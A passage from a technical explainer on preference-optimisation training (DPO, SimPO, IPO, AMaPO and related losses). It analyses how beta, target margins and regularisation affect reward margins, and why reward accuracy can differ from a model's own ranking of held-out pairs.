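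The fit is encouraging, but it comes from low-rank fine-tuning with plain gradient descent, whereas most developers use Adam or its variant AdamW. For each parameter, Adam divides a running average of the gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's typical size. If beta multiplies every gradient by five, both quantities grow fivefold and the step stays the same. Adam therefore largely cancels the factor β at the front of the pull, which removes most of the reason for calling a large beta aggressive. The cancellation fails for very small gradients, because Adam adds a small constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. Kruzhilov found that very small betas weakened training under AdamW too, on another dataset and with TRL.

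The factor σ(−βd) differs from pair to pair, so Adam can't cancel it. At a beta of 0.1, this factor gives a pair with a gap of −20 nats about 7 times as much weight as a pair with a gap of +20. At 0.5, it gives about 22,000 times as much. Beta therefore determines how much the wrongly ranked pairs dominate each update, whichever optimiser the developer uses.

Kruzhilov's remedy is to divide the DPO loss by beta, which removes the leading factor of beta from the gradient without changing which model is best. Under the same stopping rule, the final margin is then log( (1 − t)/t ) at every beta, while the gap shrinks as 1/β, as it does in theory. Kruzhilov doesn't claim that this produces better models. In eight paired runs on HelpSteer3, there was no statistically significant difference from ordinary DPO with a matched learning rate on two tests of instruction-following.

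### What a sweep of beta reveals about training

A developer who has trained the same model at several betas can use these results to learn something from the margins alone. Suppose the average margin is 0.2 at a beta of 0.1 and 1.0 at a beta of 0.5. The margin has risen in proportion to beta, so the gap is 2 nats in both runs.

A converged model would instead have the same margin at both betas, and its gap would be five times narrower at 0.5. Plain gradient descent wouldn't produce a constant gap in its first steps either, because the gap would grow with beta and the margin with beta squared. Adam does produce a constant gap early in training, while βd is still so small that σ(−βd) is close to one half for every pair. Margins that rise in proportion to beta therefore suggest that training stopped far from the optimum. In that case, the margin is larger at 0.5 only because the same gap is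 multiplied by a larger beta, which gives no reason to expect higher accuracy.

The inference is weaker when the margins are large. At a margin of 5, σ(−βd) is below 0.01, so the gradient should already be small, and a constant gap would need another explanation, such as a learning rate that had fallen to zero.

In Chen and colleagues' translation models trained only on clear pairs, a tenfold rise in beta raised the average margin on held-out clear pairs by just 22%, so the gap fell from 82 nats to 10. Kruzhilov's formula, with a tolerance chosen to match the margin at a beta of 0.1, predicts a rise of 28%. That is fairly close for a formula that describes one pair, although a single comparison is a weak test. When the training data included tied pairs, the margin hardly changed with beta, as theory predicts for a model near a finite optimum. One plausible reason is that the labels on near-ties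 are close to arbitrary and often contradict each other, so wide margins raise the training loss.

### Why SimPO and DPO margins have different scales

SimPO's beta, usually between 2 and 10, is far larger than DPO's, but this doesn't mean a stronger preference signal, because SimPO's beta multiplies an average over tokens rather than a sum. For a 200-token answer, a SimPO beta of 2.5 gives each nat of total log-probability a weight of 2.5/200, or 0.0125. DPO with a beta of 0.1 gives it eight times as much. With these betas, the two weights are equal only for 25-token answers.

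DPO margins also start at zero, whereas SimPO margins start at beta times the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities per token under the starting model. In the worked pair, the answers of 40 and 25 tokens started with log-probabilities per token of −1.5 and −2.0. At a SimPO beta of 2, the margin was therefore 1.0 before training, which raised it by only 0.58, to 1.58.

SimPO's target margin γ also raises the best margin, to log( p/(1 − p) ) + γ. For a pair on which 75% of raters agree (p = 0.75), an ideal model would have a margin of 2.10 under SimPO with γ = 1, compared with 1.10 under DPO.

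Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) studied length-normalised DPO in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO*. This method averages DPO's log-ratios over tokens, as *Limite 1B* does. They point out that it resembles SimPO with a separate target margin for each pair, set by the reference model's preference. For the worked pair at a beta of 2, the length-normalised DPO margin is 0.58, which is the part of the SimPO margin that training added.

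| Method | Beta | Margin before training | Margin after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 2 | 0 | 0.58 |
| SimPO | 2 | 1.00 | 1.58 |

All three rows describe the same two models and the same two answers. Converting the margins to a common beta wouldn't make them comparable, because the methods also treat length and the reference model differently. Reward accuracy has no units, but its meaning also differs between methods. SimPO's version counts the pairs on which the trained model gives the chosen answer a higher average log-probability per token, without comparing it to a reference model.

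### What published sweeps of beta measured

In 2024, Ahrabian and colleagues trained Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium language model on one dataset about safety and helpfulness and tested it on prompts from another. They tried DPO betas from 0.01 to 0.5, length-normalised betas from 1 to 3.5 and SimPO betas from 1 to 2.5, combined with several learning rates and training lengths. A separate reward model scored the answers that each trained model wrote, so they reported scores, win rates, drift and answer lengths, but not reward margins or reward accuracies.

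Lower betas gave higher scores under DPO, but the scores also varied more from run to run, and Ahrabian and colleagues judged 0.05 the best compromise. Most of the best length-normalised runs had betas between 1 and 2, and for SimPO they recommend 1.0 or 1.5. The best runs of the three methods scored about equally. Among lower-ranked runs, DPO did worse than the other two, and many DPO runs failed to improve on the starting model. The gain from lowering beta fits the theory, in which a smaller beta permits a wider gap, but it doesn't show whether the models also ranked unseen pairs better.

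Experiments by Meng and colleagues (2024) suggest that the best beta depends on the starting model. Raising beta lowered the KL divergence under both DPO and SimPO, although SimPO has no KL penalty. They measured the divergence on the chosen answers of held-out pairs, not on answers that the model wrote. With a base version of the Mistral model, a smaller beta could raise the win rate despite the greater drift. With an instruction-tuned Llama 3 model, a beta as high as 10 worked better. Meng and colleagues suspect that staying close to a weak reference model has little value.

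*ξ-DPO* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that beta in SimPO, setting γ aside, acts as a filter on pairs as well as a scale. If the chosen answer leads by 0.5 nats per token, the pair's gradient weight is 0.38 at a beta of 5 and 0.07 at a beta of 10, so the larger beta nearly removes the pair from training. If the rejected answer leads by the same amount, the weight rises from 4.6 to 9.9. The effect of raising beta on the whole run therefore depends on how many pairs of each kind the dataset has.

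In support, *ξ-DPO* cites win rates from the earlier work on β-DPO. As beta rose from 0.1 to 0.5, the win rate fell from 43% to 33% on pairs of answers with similar quality and rose from 7% to 31% on pairs with a clear difference in quality. These results fit the argument, but they can't confirm that filtering is the cause.

In a new experiment in the same paper, cutting γ from 6 to 1 raised SimPO's win rate from 3% to 49% on similar pairs but hardly changed it on clearly different pairs. The paper attributes this difference to the data, but beta was 2 for the similar pairs and 10 for the clearly different ones. A γ of 6 requires a lead of 3 nats per token when beta is 2 and only 0.6 when beta is 10, so beta may explain much of the difference.

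The method that the paper proposes removes beta from the margin altogether. It divides the difference between the two average log-probabilities per token by the absolute value of their sum:

ratio margin = (a_c − a_r) / |a_c + a_r|

where a_c and a_r are the averages for the chosen and rejected answers. Beta would multiply the top and the bottom equally, so it cancels. The result always lies between −1 and 1 and has the same sign as the ordinary SimPO margin without its target. For the worked pair it is 0.79/3.69, or 0.21. Training penalises the squared distance to a target ξ, but almost ignores pairs that have already passed it. On AlpacaEval 2, the method had a higher length-controlled win rate than SimPO with all four starting models, by 1.9 to 3.3 percentage points. These, too, are results about generated answers, and they leave open whether a ratio margin tracks held-out accuracy any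 better than an ordinary one.

Feng and Yang measured accuracy on unseen examples. They trained GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019, to decide whether two questions from the website Quora have the same meaning. The correct label was the chosen answer and the incorrect label was the rejected one. Their loss has no reference model, so the margin is positive exactly when the model assigns the correct label a higher probability. Classification accuracy is therefore the share of examples with a positive margin.

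| Beta | Accuracy on 40,430 development examples |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89.72% |
| 0.2 | 89.75% |
| 0.5 | 89.69% |

Feng and Yang attribute the slightly lower accuracy at a beta of 0.5 to overly aggressive updates. But the accuracies differ by at most 0.06 percentage points, or about 24 examples, and each has a standard error of 0.15 points. They ran each setting once. A later run with a beta of 0.2 and the same learning rate reached 90.05%, so whatever differed between those two runs changed accuracy five times as much as beta did. They also used AdamW, which would cancel most of the effect they describe, and they report no margins or update sizes that could confirm their explanation.

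The sweep is better evidence that held-out accuracy can stay almost the same when beta changes fivefold. The test is narrow because supervised training had already brought the model to 89.87% accuracy and the task has only two possible answers. Testing this on open-ended text requires margin and accuracy from the same runs, which Liu and colleagues report for small models trained on dialogue.

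## Why training keeps widening margins and how regularisation limits it

The DPO loss for a training pair, −log σ(m), falls as the pair's margin m grows, at every beta. The loss stays above zero for any finite margin, so pairs that the model already ranks correctly still contribute to the gradient, each weighted by σ(−m).

| Margin | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
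| 2 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

A single pair with a margin of 5 has little influence, but correctly ranked pairs usually outnumber incorrectly ranked ones. If 90 of 100 training pairs have a margin of 2 and the other 10 have a margin of −2, the 90 pairs have a total weight of 10.7 and the 10 pairs have a total weight of 8.8. About 55% of the weight then goes to widening margins that are already positive. Once the 90 pairs reach a margin of 5, their total weight drops to 0.6.

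Margin growth slows but never stops. If each step raises a pair's margin by exactly that pair's weight, the margin reaches 2 after 8 steps, 5 after about 150 and 10 after about 22,000. Adam weakens this slowdown because its steps stay about the same size when the weights of all the pairs shrink together. Margins can then keep growing at close to their earlier pace until the learning rate falls.

### Separable data

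The same thing happens in a linear classifier, a much simpler model that multiplies each feature of an example by a parameter and adds up the results. For a preference pair, the total is the margin. The training data are separable if some set of parameters gives every pair a positive margin. Doubling those parameters doubles every margin, which lowers the loss on every pair without changing which response the model prefers. So no finite set of parameters minimises the loss, and the parameters grow without limit as gradient descent drives the loss towards zero.

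Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that the proportions between the parameters do settle, approaching those of the max-margin classifier. This classifier makes the smallest training margin as large as possible for parameters of a given overall size. The convergence is very slow, which they use to explain why further training can help after the classifier gets every training example right, even if the validation loss is rising.

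Growth in the parameters alone is enough to produce large held-out margins with accuracy at chance. Suppose a linear classifier gives three training pairs margins of 0.5, 1 and 2, and gives two held-out pairs margins of 3 and −0.5. Multiplying its parameters by ten has these effects:

| | Original parameters | Ten times as large |
|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Average training loss | 0.30 | 0.002 |
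| Average held-out margin | 1.25 | 12.5 |
| Held-out accuracy | 50% | 50% |
| Average held-out loss | 0.51 | 2.50 |

In a real run the proportions change too, so accuracy can rise or fall while the margins grow. The log of *zephyr-7b-beta* looks like a mild case, since the evaluation margin and loss both grew while accuracy barely changed. The theorem covers linear classifiers, not language models, but the scaling argument also applies to any model flexible enough to rank all its training pairs correctly and then widen every margin further. A network with billions of parameters can usually do this with a few thousand pairs, unless some labels contradict each other.

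### One verdict per pair

Azar and colleagues argued that DPO is especially prone to this problem because of how it uses the labels. When each pair has one recorded verdict, the share p in the formula for the best margin, log(p/(1 − p)), is 1, so the best margin is infinite even if a larger panel would have split 60 to 40.

Dividing an infinite margin by beta gives an infinite gap, whatever the value of beta. The optimal model therefore gives the rejected answer a probability of zero, however likely that answer was under the reference model, and beta no longer limits drift. The optimal gap is already large before p reaches 1. At a beta of 0.1, it is 46 nats when 99% of raters agree and 92 nats when 99.99% agree.

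RLHF has some accidental protection against ever-widening margins. Its separate reward model usually underfits the preference labels, so its rewards stay finite and the KL penalty still has an effect. DPO lacks this protection because it skips the reward model.

The argument is about the optimum, and real runs stop before they reach it. Under Kruzhilov's formula, the gap in a stopped run is finite and still depends on beta. Contradictory labels on similar pairs, such as Chen and colleagues' tied translations, can also make the optimum itself finite. An infinite gap on the training pairs doesn't determine the sign of the margin on any other pair, so removing that gap would limit the size of the margins but wouldn't necessarily improve held-out accuracy.

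### Losses with a finite best margin

IPO's squared loss has its minimum at a gap of 1/(2τ), or 5 nats when τ is 0.1. With that τ, the push on a pair with gap d is 2 × (5 − d). The push is 10 at a gap of zero, falls to zero at 5 nats and is negative beyond that, so training narrows any gap wider than 5 nats. A correctly ranked pair with a gap of 20 nats has a push of −30, three times as strong as the push on a pair with no gap.

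Label smoothing keeps the logistic loss but treats each label as possibly wrong. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, write the smoothed loss as a weighted average, where e is the assumed share of flipped labels:

L_smooth = −(1 − e) × log σ(m) − e × log σ(−m)

The push on a pair becomes (1 − e) − σ(m), which is zero when σ(m) = 1 − e. The best margin is therefore

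m = log( (1 − e)/e )

When e is 0.1, this is 2.2, or a gap of 22 nats at a beta of 0.1. The table compares the push under DPO, label smoothing and a logistic loss with a target margin γ of 1, as in SimPO.

| Margin | DPO | Label smoothing, e = 0.1 | Target margin, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.007 | −0.09 | 0.02 |

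IPO and label smoothing limit the size of the margin but in theory don't change its sign. If many raters judge the same pair and 75% prefer the chosen answer, the ideal margin is 1.10 under DPO and 0.85 under label smoothing with e = 0.1, and the ideal gap under IPO with τ = 0.1 is 2.5 nats. All three are positive when more than half of the raters prefer the chosen answer and negative when fewer than half do. With unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model, the three losses would therefore rank the two answers in every pair the same way.

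Any gain in accuracy on unseen pairs must therefore come from how a limited model learns from limited data. Regularisation may reduce how closely the model fits mislabelled pairs. Label smoothing helps only a little with this, reducing the push on a pair with a margin of −5 from 0.99 to 0.89. IPO makes the problem worse for pairs with large negative margins. At a beta of 0.1, a margin of −5 is a gap of −50 nats, where the push is 110, eleven times the push at a gap of zero.

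Published comparisons of these losses mostly measure generated answers. Meng and colleagues trained four models with each method and found that IPO had a lower length-controlled win rate than DPO on all four, for example 11.8% against 15.1% on the base version of Mistral. Sun and colleagues tested label smoothing by randomly flipping some training labels before training an instruction-tuned Mistral model with SimPO. They averaged three win rates, two from AlpacaEval 2 and one from Arena-Hard, which also uses an AI judge.

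| Labels flipped | SimPO | SimPO with label smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.9% | 27.1% |
| 10% | 24.9% | 25.9% |
| 20% | 23.1% | 24.1% |

Smoothing helped more with flipped labels, as one would expect, but only by about one point. That is less than the standard error of a single AlpacaEval 2 win rate in the run without flipped labels, which was about 1.4 points. Neither set of win rates measures the share of unseen pairs with a positive margin.

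### A KL penalty and a supervised loss

A developer can also add λ × KL(π ‖ π_ref) to the loss. This penalty limits margins only indirectly, when the parameter changes that widen them also alter the answers that the model generates. The KL divergence is an average over those generated answers, which almost never include the ones in the dataset. In the worked pair, the reference model gives the rejected answer a log-probability of −50 nats, so it would write that exact text about once in 5 × 10²¹ attempts. Making that text even less likely has almost no direct effect on the penalty.

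The direct KL penalty is limited even when the answers are common. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers and the reference model gives each a probability of 50%. Making the chosen answer certain raises the KL divergence to only ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The divergence is practically the same for a gap of 200 nats as for a gap of 20, so the penalty does almost nothing to stop the gap growing from 20 to 200.

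A KL penalty might improve accuracy on unseen pairs by preserving useful knowledge from the reference model, but it might also preserve that model's mistakes. Which effect is larger depends on how good the reference model is.

Other methods add a supervised loss on the chosen answer, −λ × log π(y_c|x). One of them, contrastive preference optimisation, combines it with a DPO loss that has no reference model. The added term raises the chosen answer's log-probability, which can't go above zero. In the worked pair, that log-probability is −58 nats after training, so it can rise by at most 58 more. The rejected answer's log-probability can fall without limit, so the optimal margin is still infinite. The supervised term influences whether the margin comes from a more probable chosen answer or a less probable rejected one.

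Teaching the model to imitate good answers could help it recognise other good answers. In Meng and colleagues' comparison, contrastive preference optimisation had a lower length-controlled win rate than DPO with all four models. However, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the supervised term, because contrastive preference optimisation also drops the reference model.

### SimPO's target margin and held-out accuracy

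SimPO keeps widening a pair's margin after it passes γ, which is often called the target margin. In the table of pushes, a pair with a margin of 2 still has a push of 0.27 when γ is 1, more than twice its push under DPO. With one verdict per pair, the best margin is still infinite. Raising γ makes margins larger, whereas the regularisers above limit them.

The target margin, γ, has the most direct evidence of improving how models rank unseen pairs. In 2024, Meng and colleagues trained the base version of Mistral with several values of γ and measured reward accuracy on held-out pairs and the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2. As γ increased, accuracy rose, while the win rate rose at first and then fell. In a separate comparison with the same model, changing γ from zero to a tuned value raised the win rate from 16.8% to 21.5%. With the instruction-tuned version, the increase was much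 smaller, from 30.9% to 32.1%.

A larger γ also spread the margins more widely and lowered the average log-probability of the chosen answers. Meng and colleagues suspect a trade-off between representing the true rewards accurately and keeping the model's probabilities well calibrated. If the chosen answers become too improbable, the model may write poor text even though it ranks the dataset's answers better than before. A developer who tunes γ only for held-out accuracy could therefore end up with a model that generates worse text.

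It isn't clear why accuracy rose. A larger γ keeps the gradient large for longer, which may have had much the same effect as more training. It also shifts relative weight towards correctly ranked pairs. A pair with a margin of −2 has about 7.4 times the weight of a pair with a margin of 2 when γ is 0, and about 3.5 times when γ is 1. Accuracy on unseen pairs improved despite this shift, which is some evidence against the view that training already gives correctly ranked pairs too much weight.

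### The reference gap as a target margin

DPO can be read as having a target margin too, one that differs from pair to pair. Write g for the trained model's log-probability of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, and g_ref for the same difference under the reference model. The log-ratio gap is d = g − g_ref. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, show that as beta grows without limit,

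L_DPO / β → max( 0, g_ref − g )

The right-hand side is a margin-ranking loss, which is standard for training systems to sort items by relevance. It falls to zero once g reaches its target, g_ref. If the reference model ranks the rejected answer above the preferred one, g_ref is negative, so the loss can be zero while the trained model still ranks the rejected answer higher.

This happens in the worked pair, where g_ref is −10 nats and g is −2. In the limit the loss is zero, but at a beta of 0.1 the pair still has a weight of 0.31, so training keeps pushing g in the right direction. The weight is one half when g is at the target, and beyond that the push weakens but doesn't stop. How much it weakens by the time g reaches zero depends on how wrong the reference model was. If g_ref is −10, reaching zero takes a margin of 1, where the weight is 0.27. If g_ref is −50, it takes a margin of 5,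 where the weight is 0.007.

Yang and colleagues' remedy, constrained preference optimisation, subtracts an additional margin from the DPO margin inside the loss:

additional margin = γ × ( 1/π_ref(y_c|x) + 1/π_ref(y_r|x) )

The formula can't work as printed for whole answers because 1/π_ref(y_c|x) is too large. In the worked pair it is e⁶⁰, or about 10²⁶, so an implementation presumably uses something like a probability per token. The ranking analysis of the remedy also has a gap. If the additional margin stays fixed while beta grows without limit, its contribution to L/β shrinks to zero and the target returns to g_ref. The correction remains in the limit only if γ grows in proportion to beta.

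With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the method won 32.6% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, against 28.9% for DPO and 30.0% for SimPO, though its 90% confidence interval overlaps SimPO's. Replacing negative reference gaps with zero gave a length-controlled win rate of only 23.9% on AlpacaEval 2, against 34.0% for the full method, so removing negative targets can't fully explain the method's gains. Yang and colleagues say that curves of preference accuracy during training would usefully add to their results. Without them, it is uncertain whether non-negative targets improve the ranking of unseen pairs.

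### Whether DPO spends too much on correctly ranked pairs

Deng, Feng and Lei (2025), in *AMaPO*, also treat the reference gap as a target. They call a pair correctly ranked if the trained model itself gives the chosen answer the higher probability, which is the test behind ranking accuracy. Comparing the model's score, β × g, with the target, β × g_ref, gives four cases:

| Case | Trained model's own order | Score and target | Weight | Deng and colleagues' description |
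|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | At or above target | 0.5 or less | Ideal |
| 2 | Correct | Below target | More than 0.5 | Overfitting |
| 3 | Wrong | At or above target | 0.5 or less | Underfitting |
| 4 | Wrong | Below target | More than 0.5 | Ideal |

"Overfitting" here means a strong push on a pair that the model already ranks correctly, not the usual sense of fitting the training data at the expense of new data. The worked pair is an example of case 3 because the model still favours the rejected answer, but the weight is only 0.31. A fixed positive target, as in SimPO, rules out case 3 because a wrongly ranked pair scores zero or less and can't have reached the target.

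Deng and colleagues claim that DPO gives excessively large gradients to correctly ranked pairs. If "correctly ranked" means a positive reward margin, the claim doesn't hold for any single pair, because the weight on a pair's gradient falls from 0.88 at a margin of −2 to 0.12 at 2 and 0.007 at 5. Correctly ranked pairs can still account for more than half of the total weight when there are many with modest margins.

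The claim is stronger under Deng and colleagues' definition. At the first training step every margin is zero, so every pair has a weight of 0.5. A pair that the starting model ranks correctly by 50 nats has the same weight as one it ranks wrongly by 50 nats. DPO's weights therefore don't depend on the model's ranking at the start, and later they depend only on how the model has changed since then.

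### How AMaPO sets its margin

AMaPO starts from SimPO and replaces the fixed γ with a target for each pair. Let r be the pair's SimPO margin before subtracting any target, and let μ and s be the average and standard deviation of r in the current training batch. The method computes

a = max( 0, μ × (μ − r)/s )

and sets the target to β × e^a if a is above zero, or to zero otherwise. Pairs below the batch average receive a target that grows with their distance from it, and pairs above the average receive none. Training treats the target as a constant when it computes the gradient. The table shows the weights for an invented batch with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. Beta is 3, the value that worked best in Deng and colleagues' tests with Llama-3-8B-Base.

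| Margin r | AMaPO target | AMaPO weight | Weight with γ = 1 | Weight with no target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 8.2 | 0.9999 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| 0.9 | 3.2 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.02 | 0.007 |

AMaPO concentrates on the wrongly ranked pair, but it also gives a weight of 0.90 to a correctly ranked pair just below the batch average, while a nearly identical pair just above the average gets 0.25. The jump occurs because e^a is at least 1, so any nonzero target is at least beta. AMaPO therefore separates pairs by whether they are above the batch average rather than by whether they are ranked correctly. If the batch average is negative, the formula as written gives targets to the pairs above the average instead.

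### AMaPO's accuracy on new pairs

Deng and colleagues tested ranking accuracy on RM-Bench, a benchmark of subtle differences between answers, and on answers from the UltraFeedback dataset. In the hardest UltraFeedback test, neither the prompts nor the models that wrote the answers appeared in the training data.

| Starting model | RM-Bench: DPO | SimPO | AMaPO | New prompts and answer models: DPO | SimPO | AMaPO |
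|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B Base | 55.8% | 56.5% | 58.1% | 67.4% | 75.9% | 83.0% |
| Llama-3-8B Base | 54.6% | 56.9% | 58.6% | 60.3% | 76.3% | 76.9% |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | 53.2% | 54.9% | 55.5% | 72.9% | 85.6% | 90.9% |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | 53.4% | 55.7% | 56.5% | 66.2% | 93.2% | 94.3% |

AMaPO beat SimPO in all eight comparisons, by 0.6 to 1.7 points on RM-Bench and by 0.6 to 7.0 points on UltraFeedback. The UltraFeedback gains are large for the two Mistral models and about a point or less for the two Llama models. Deng and colleagues say that AMaPO had the best results in all the UltraFeedback tests with new prompts or new answer models, but SimPO was ahead in 2 of those 12 tests. SimPO was also ahead for both Llama models on pairs whose prompts and answer models were both used in training.

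All the methods are far from ranking RM-Bench pairs reliably. In the benchmark's hard category, the better answer has the worse style, and AMaPO ranked only 16% to 25% of those pairs correctly. Scores so far below chance suggest that the models were mostly following style. DPO did worse, at 13% to 19%. But in the easy category, where the better answer also has the better style, DPO had the highest accuracy of the methods with three of the four models.

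Two features of the tests limit what the accuracies can show. First, the UltraFeedback pairs with new prompts or new answer models consist of the highest- and lowest-scoring answers, which makes them easier to rank. This probably explains why SimPO's accuracy with Mistral Base was higher on new prompts (91%) than on training prompts (78%). Second, DPO trains a margin relative to the reference model, but the tests don't use the reference model, so DPO's low scores don't establish that its reward margins had the wrong sign.

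Deng and colleagues' ablations, which removed one part of the method at a time, give mixed support for training less strongly on well-ranked pairs. Removing the rule that sets the target for these pairs to zero lowered the length-controlled win rate of Llama-3-8B Base from 26.3% to 22.3%. For the instruction-tuned version, the same change raised the win rate from 46.1% to 48.6%, but lowered the MT-Bench score from 7.2 to 6.7.

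### Larger targets for clear pairs

Sun and colleagues' method, γ-PO, adjusts the target in the opposite direction, giving larger targets to pairs with wide margins and smaller ones to pairs with narrow or negative margins. They reason that narrow margins often come from ambiguous or wrong labels. Under SimPO with a Mistral model, they found that most training pairs had margins close to zero, so how a method treats those pairs could matter a great deal.

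For each pair, the method sets a target γ_i to make −log σ(m − γ_i) small. Lowering a target always reduces this quantity, especially for pairs with low margins. A penalty with weight τ (unrelated to IPO's τ) keeps the targets from becoming too unequal. The resulting targets rise with the margin along an S-shaped curve and stay within a moderate range. Sun and colleagues show that this works approximately like label smoothing, with more smoothing for ambiguous pairs.

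γ-PO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 for all four instruction-tuned models when added to SimPO, by 1.1 points for Llama 3 and Gemma 2, 1.9 for Mistral and 5.7 for Qwen2.5. AMaPO, which uses the opposite policy, raised it by 1.4 points for Llama-3-8B Instruct and 2.4 for Mistral-7B Instruct. The two sets of experiments used different reward models to label the pairs, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But if both policies can raise the win rate over SimPO, a higher win rate is poor evidence that either policy gives more weight to the pairs that need it.

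Which method suits a low-margin training pair depends on whether its label is right. If the pair is correctly labelled but difficult, a larger target helps to correct a real mistake. A wrong label makes a larger target reinforce the error, which justifies γ-PO's smaller one. With 20% of the labels flipped, γ-PO had an average win rate of 24.7%, compared with 24.1% for label smoothing and 23.1% for plain SimPO, so its advantage over smoothing was small even in conditions that should suit it. The margin alone is not enough to tell whether a pair is difficult or mislabelled. A direct test would train models with both methods on the same data, with a known share of flipped labels, and then count the positive margins on held-out pairs with reliable labels.

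## When the margin is positive but the model still favours the rejected answer

Reward accuracy judges the trained model against the reference model, while ranking accuracy looks only at the trained model's own order. In terms of g and g_ref, the leads in log-probability that the trained model and the reference model give the chosen answer, the two measures are:

reward accuracy: the share of pairs with g > g_ref

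ranking accuracy: the share of pairs with g > 0

The conditions are identical only when g_ref is zero. On any other pair, the two measures can disagree.

### One pair, two verdicts

Suppose the reference model favours the rejected answer by 20 nats (g_ref = −20) and beta is 0.1. The reward margin is then 0.1 × (g + 20).

| Reward margin | DPO loss | Trained model's preference | Reward accuracy | Ranking accuracy |
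|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.474 | Rejected answer, by 15 nats | Correct | Wrong |
| 1.5 | 0.201 | Rejected answer, by 5 nats | Correct | Wrong |
| 2.0 | 0.127 | None | Correct | Tied |
| 3.0 | 0.049 | Chosen answer, by 10 nats | Correct | Correct |

At a margin of 1.5, the model has closed 15 nats of the 20-nat gap, and the pair counts as correct for reward accuracy. But the model still gives the rejected answer about 150 times the probability of the chosen one. It favours the chosen answer only above a margin of 2, where the loss is below 0.127, less than a fifth of its starting value. If every pair in a dataset looked like this one at a margin of 1.5, reward accuracy would be 100% and ranking accuracy would be zero.

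The measures can also disagree in the other direction. If the reference model favours the chosen answer by 20 nats and training reduces that lead to 5 nats, the margin is −1.5. The pair then counts as wrong in reward accuracy, even though the model still favours the chosen answer.

### Two theorems about misordered pairs

Angelica Chen, Sadhika Malladi and colleagues proved two theorems in 2024, in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, that explain the worked pair. The first gives the loss at which the order flips. Let c be the reference model's lead for the rejected answer in nats, so that c = −g_ref. The trained model ranks the pair correctly if and only if

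L_DPO ≤ −log σ( β × c )

The theorem holds because the margin, β × (g + c), is at least β × c exactly when g is zero or more, and the loss falls as the margin rises. The theorem counts a tie as correct.

The required loss shrinks very quickly as c grows. In the table, beta is 0.1. The last column uses the simplified calculation from the previous section, in which each step raises a pair's margin by exactly its weight.

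| Reference model's lead for the rejected answer | Margin needed | Loss needed | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 nats | 0.5 | 0.474 | 1 |
| 20 nats | 2 | 0.127 | 8 |
| 50 nats | 5 | 0.0067 | about 150 |
| 100 nats | 10 | 0.000045 | about 22,000 |

If each token lowers an answer's log-probability by about 2 nats, a rejected answer that is 25 tokens shorter than the chosen one starts with a lead of 50 nats because of its length alone. A lead that large therefore doesn't require a reference model with strange preferences.

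Yang and colleagues write that training can get trapped in the region where the loss falls but the order stays wrong. That fits a pair with a lead of 50 nats. But the pair in the worked example still has a weight of 0.12 when its order flips, so its progress is slower but hardly blocked.

IPO has a stricter limit because it trains the margin towards a fixed target. If the reference model favours the rejected answer by more than that target, the trained model will still favour it when the loss reaches zero. In the worked example, the reference model favours the rejected answer by 20 nats, so training to a target of 5 nats would still leave that answer ahead by 15. The optimum ranks this pair correctly only if τ is below 0.025, which raises the target above 20 nats.

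The second theorem describes an ideal model, trained perfectly on the true share p of raters who prefer the chosen answer. It restates the optimal-margin formula in terms of the model's own ordering:

g = g_ref + (1/β) × log( p/(1 − p) )

For the worked pair, g is above zero only if more than 88% of raters prefer the chosen answer. If 75% do, the ideal model still favours the rejected answer by 9 nats. This happens even when optimisation succeeds, because the objectives of both RLHF and DPO, which the theorem covers, balance the raters' preferences against the reference model's probabilities.

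### Ranking accuracy in released models

Chen, Malladi and colleagues tested how released models rank answers, using samples of 1,000 examples from common preference datasets. Most preference-tuned models had a ranking accuracy below 60%. The table compares two DPO models of that period with the supervised models they started from. The first figure in each cell is based on log-probabilities divided by answer length, and the second on log-probabilities without that adjustment.

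| Model | Anthropic's dialogue data | Stanford Human Preferences | AlpacaFarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 2 7B, supervised | 51.8% / 46.7% | 44.4% / 23.4% | 53.2% / 41.9% |
| Tulu 2 7B, after DPO | 51.4% / 46.1% | 45.3% / 23.4% | 53.4% / 42.1% |
| Zephyr 7B, supervised | 49.5% / 46.2% | 43.9% / 23.5% | 54.5% / 41.5% |
| Zephyr 7B, after DPO | 50.9% / 46.5% | 42.5% / 23.4% | 54.3% / 42.1% |

DPO changed no figure by more than 1.4 percentage points. The figures without length normalisation are all below 50%, probably because people tend to prefer longer answers, which have lower total log-probabilities. The length-normalised figures are higher, but they reflect less directly what a model would generate, because it doesn't generate text from length-normalised probabilities.

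Accuracy was high on only one dataset, a synthetic set of instructions. Zephyr reached 95.1% on it with length normalisation, but its supervised version had already reached 94.3%.

Chen, Malladi and colleagues also used the second theorem to calculate the accuracy an ideally trained model would achieve. The calculation requires the share of raters who agreed with each label, so they used AlpacaFarm, where four people had judged each pair. Four tuned models fell short of the ideal accuracy by 19 to 59 percentage points.

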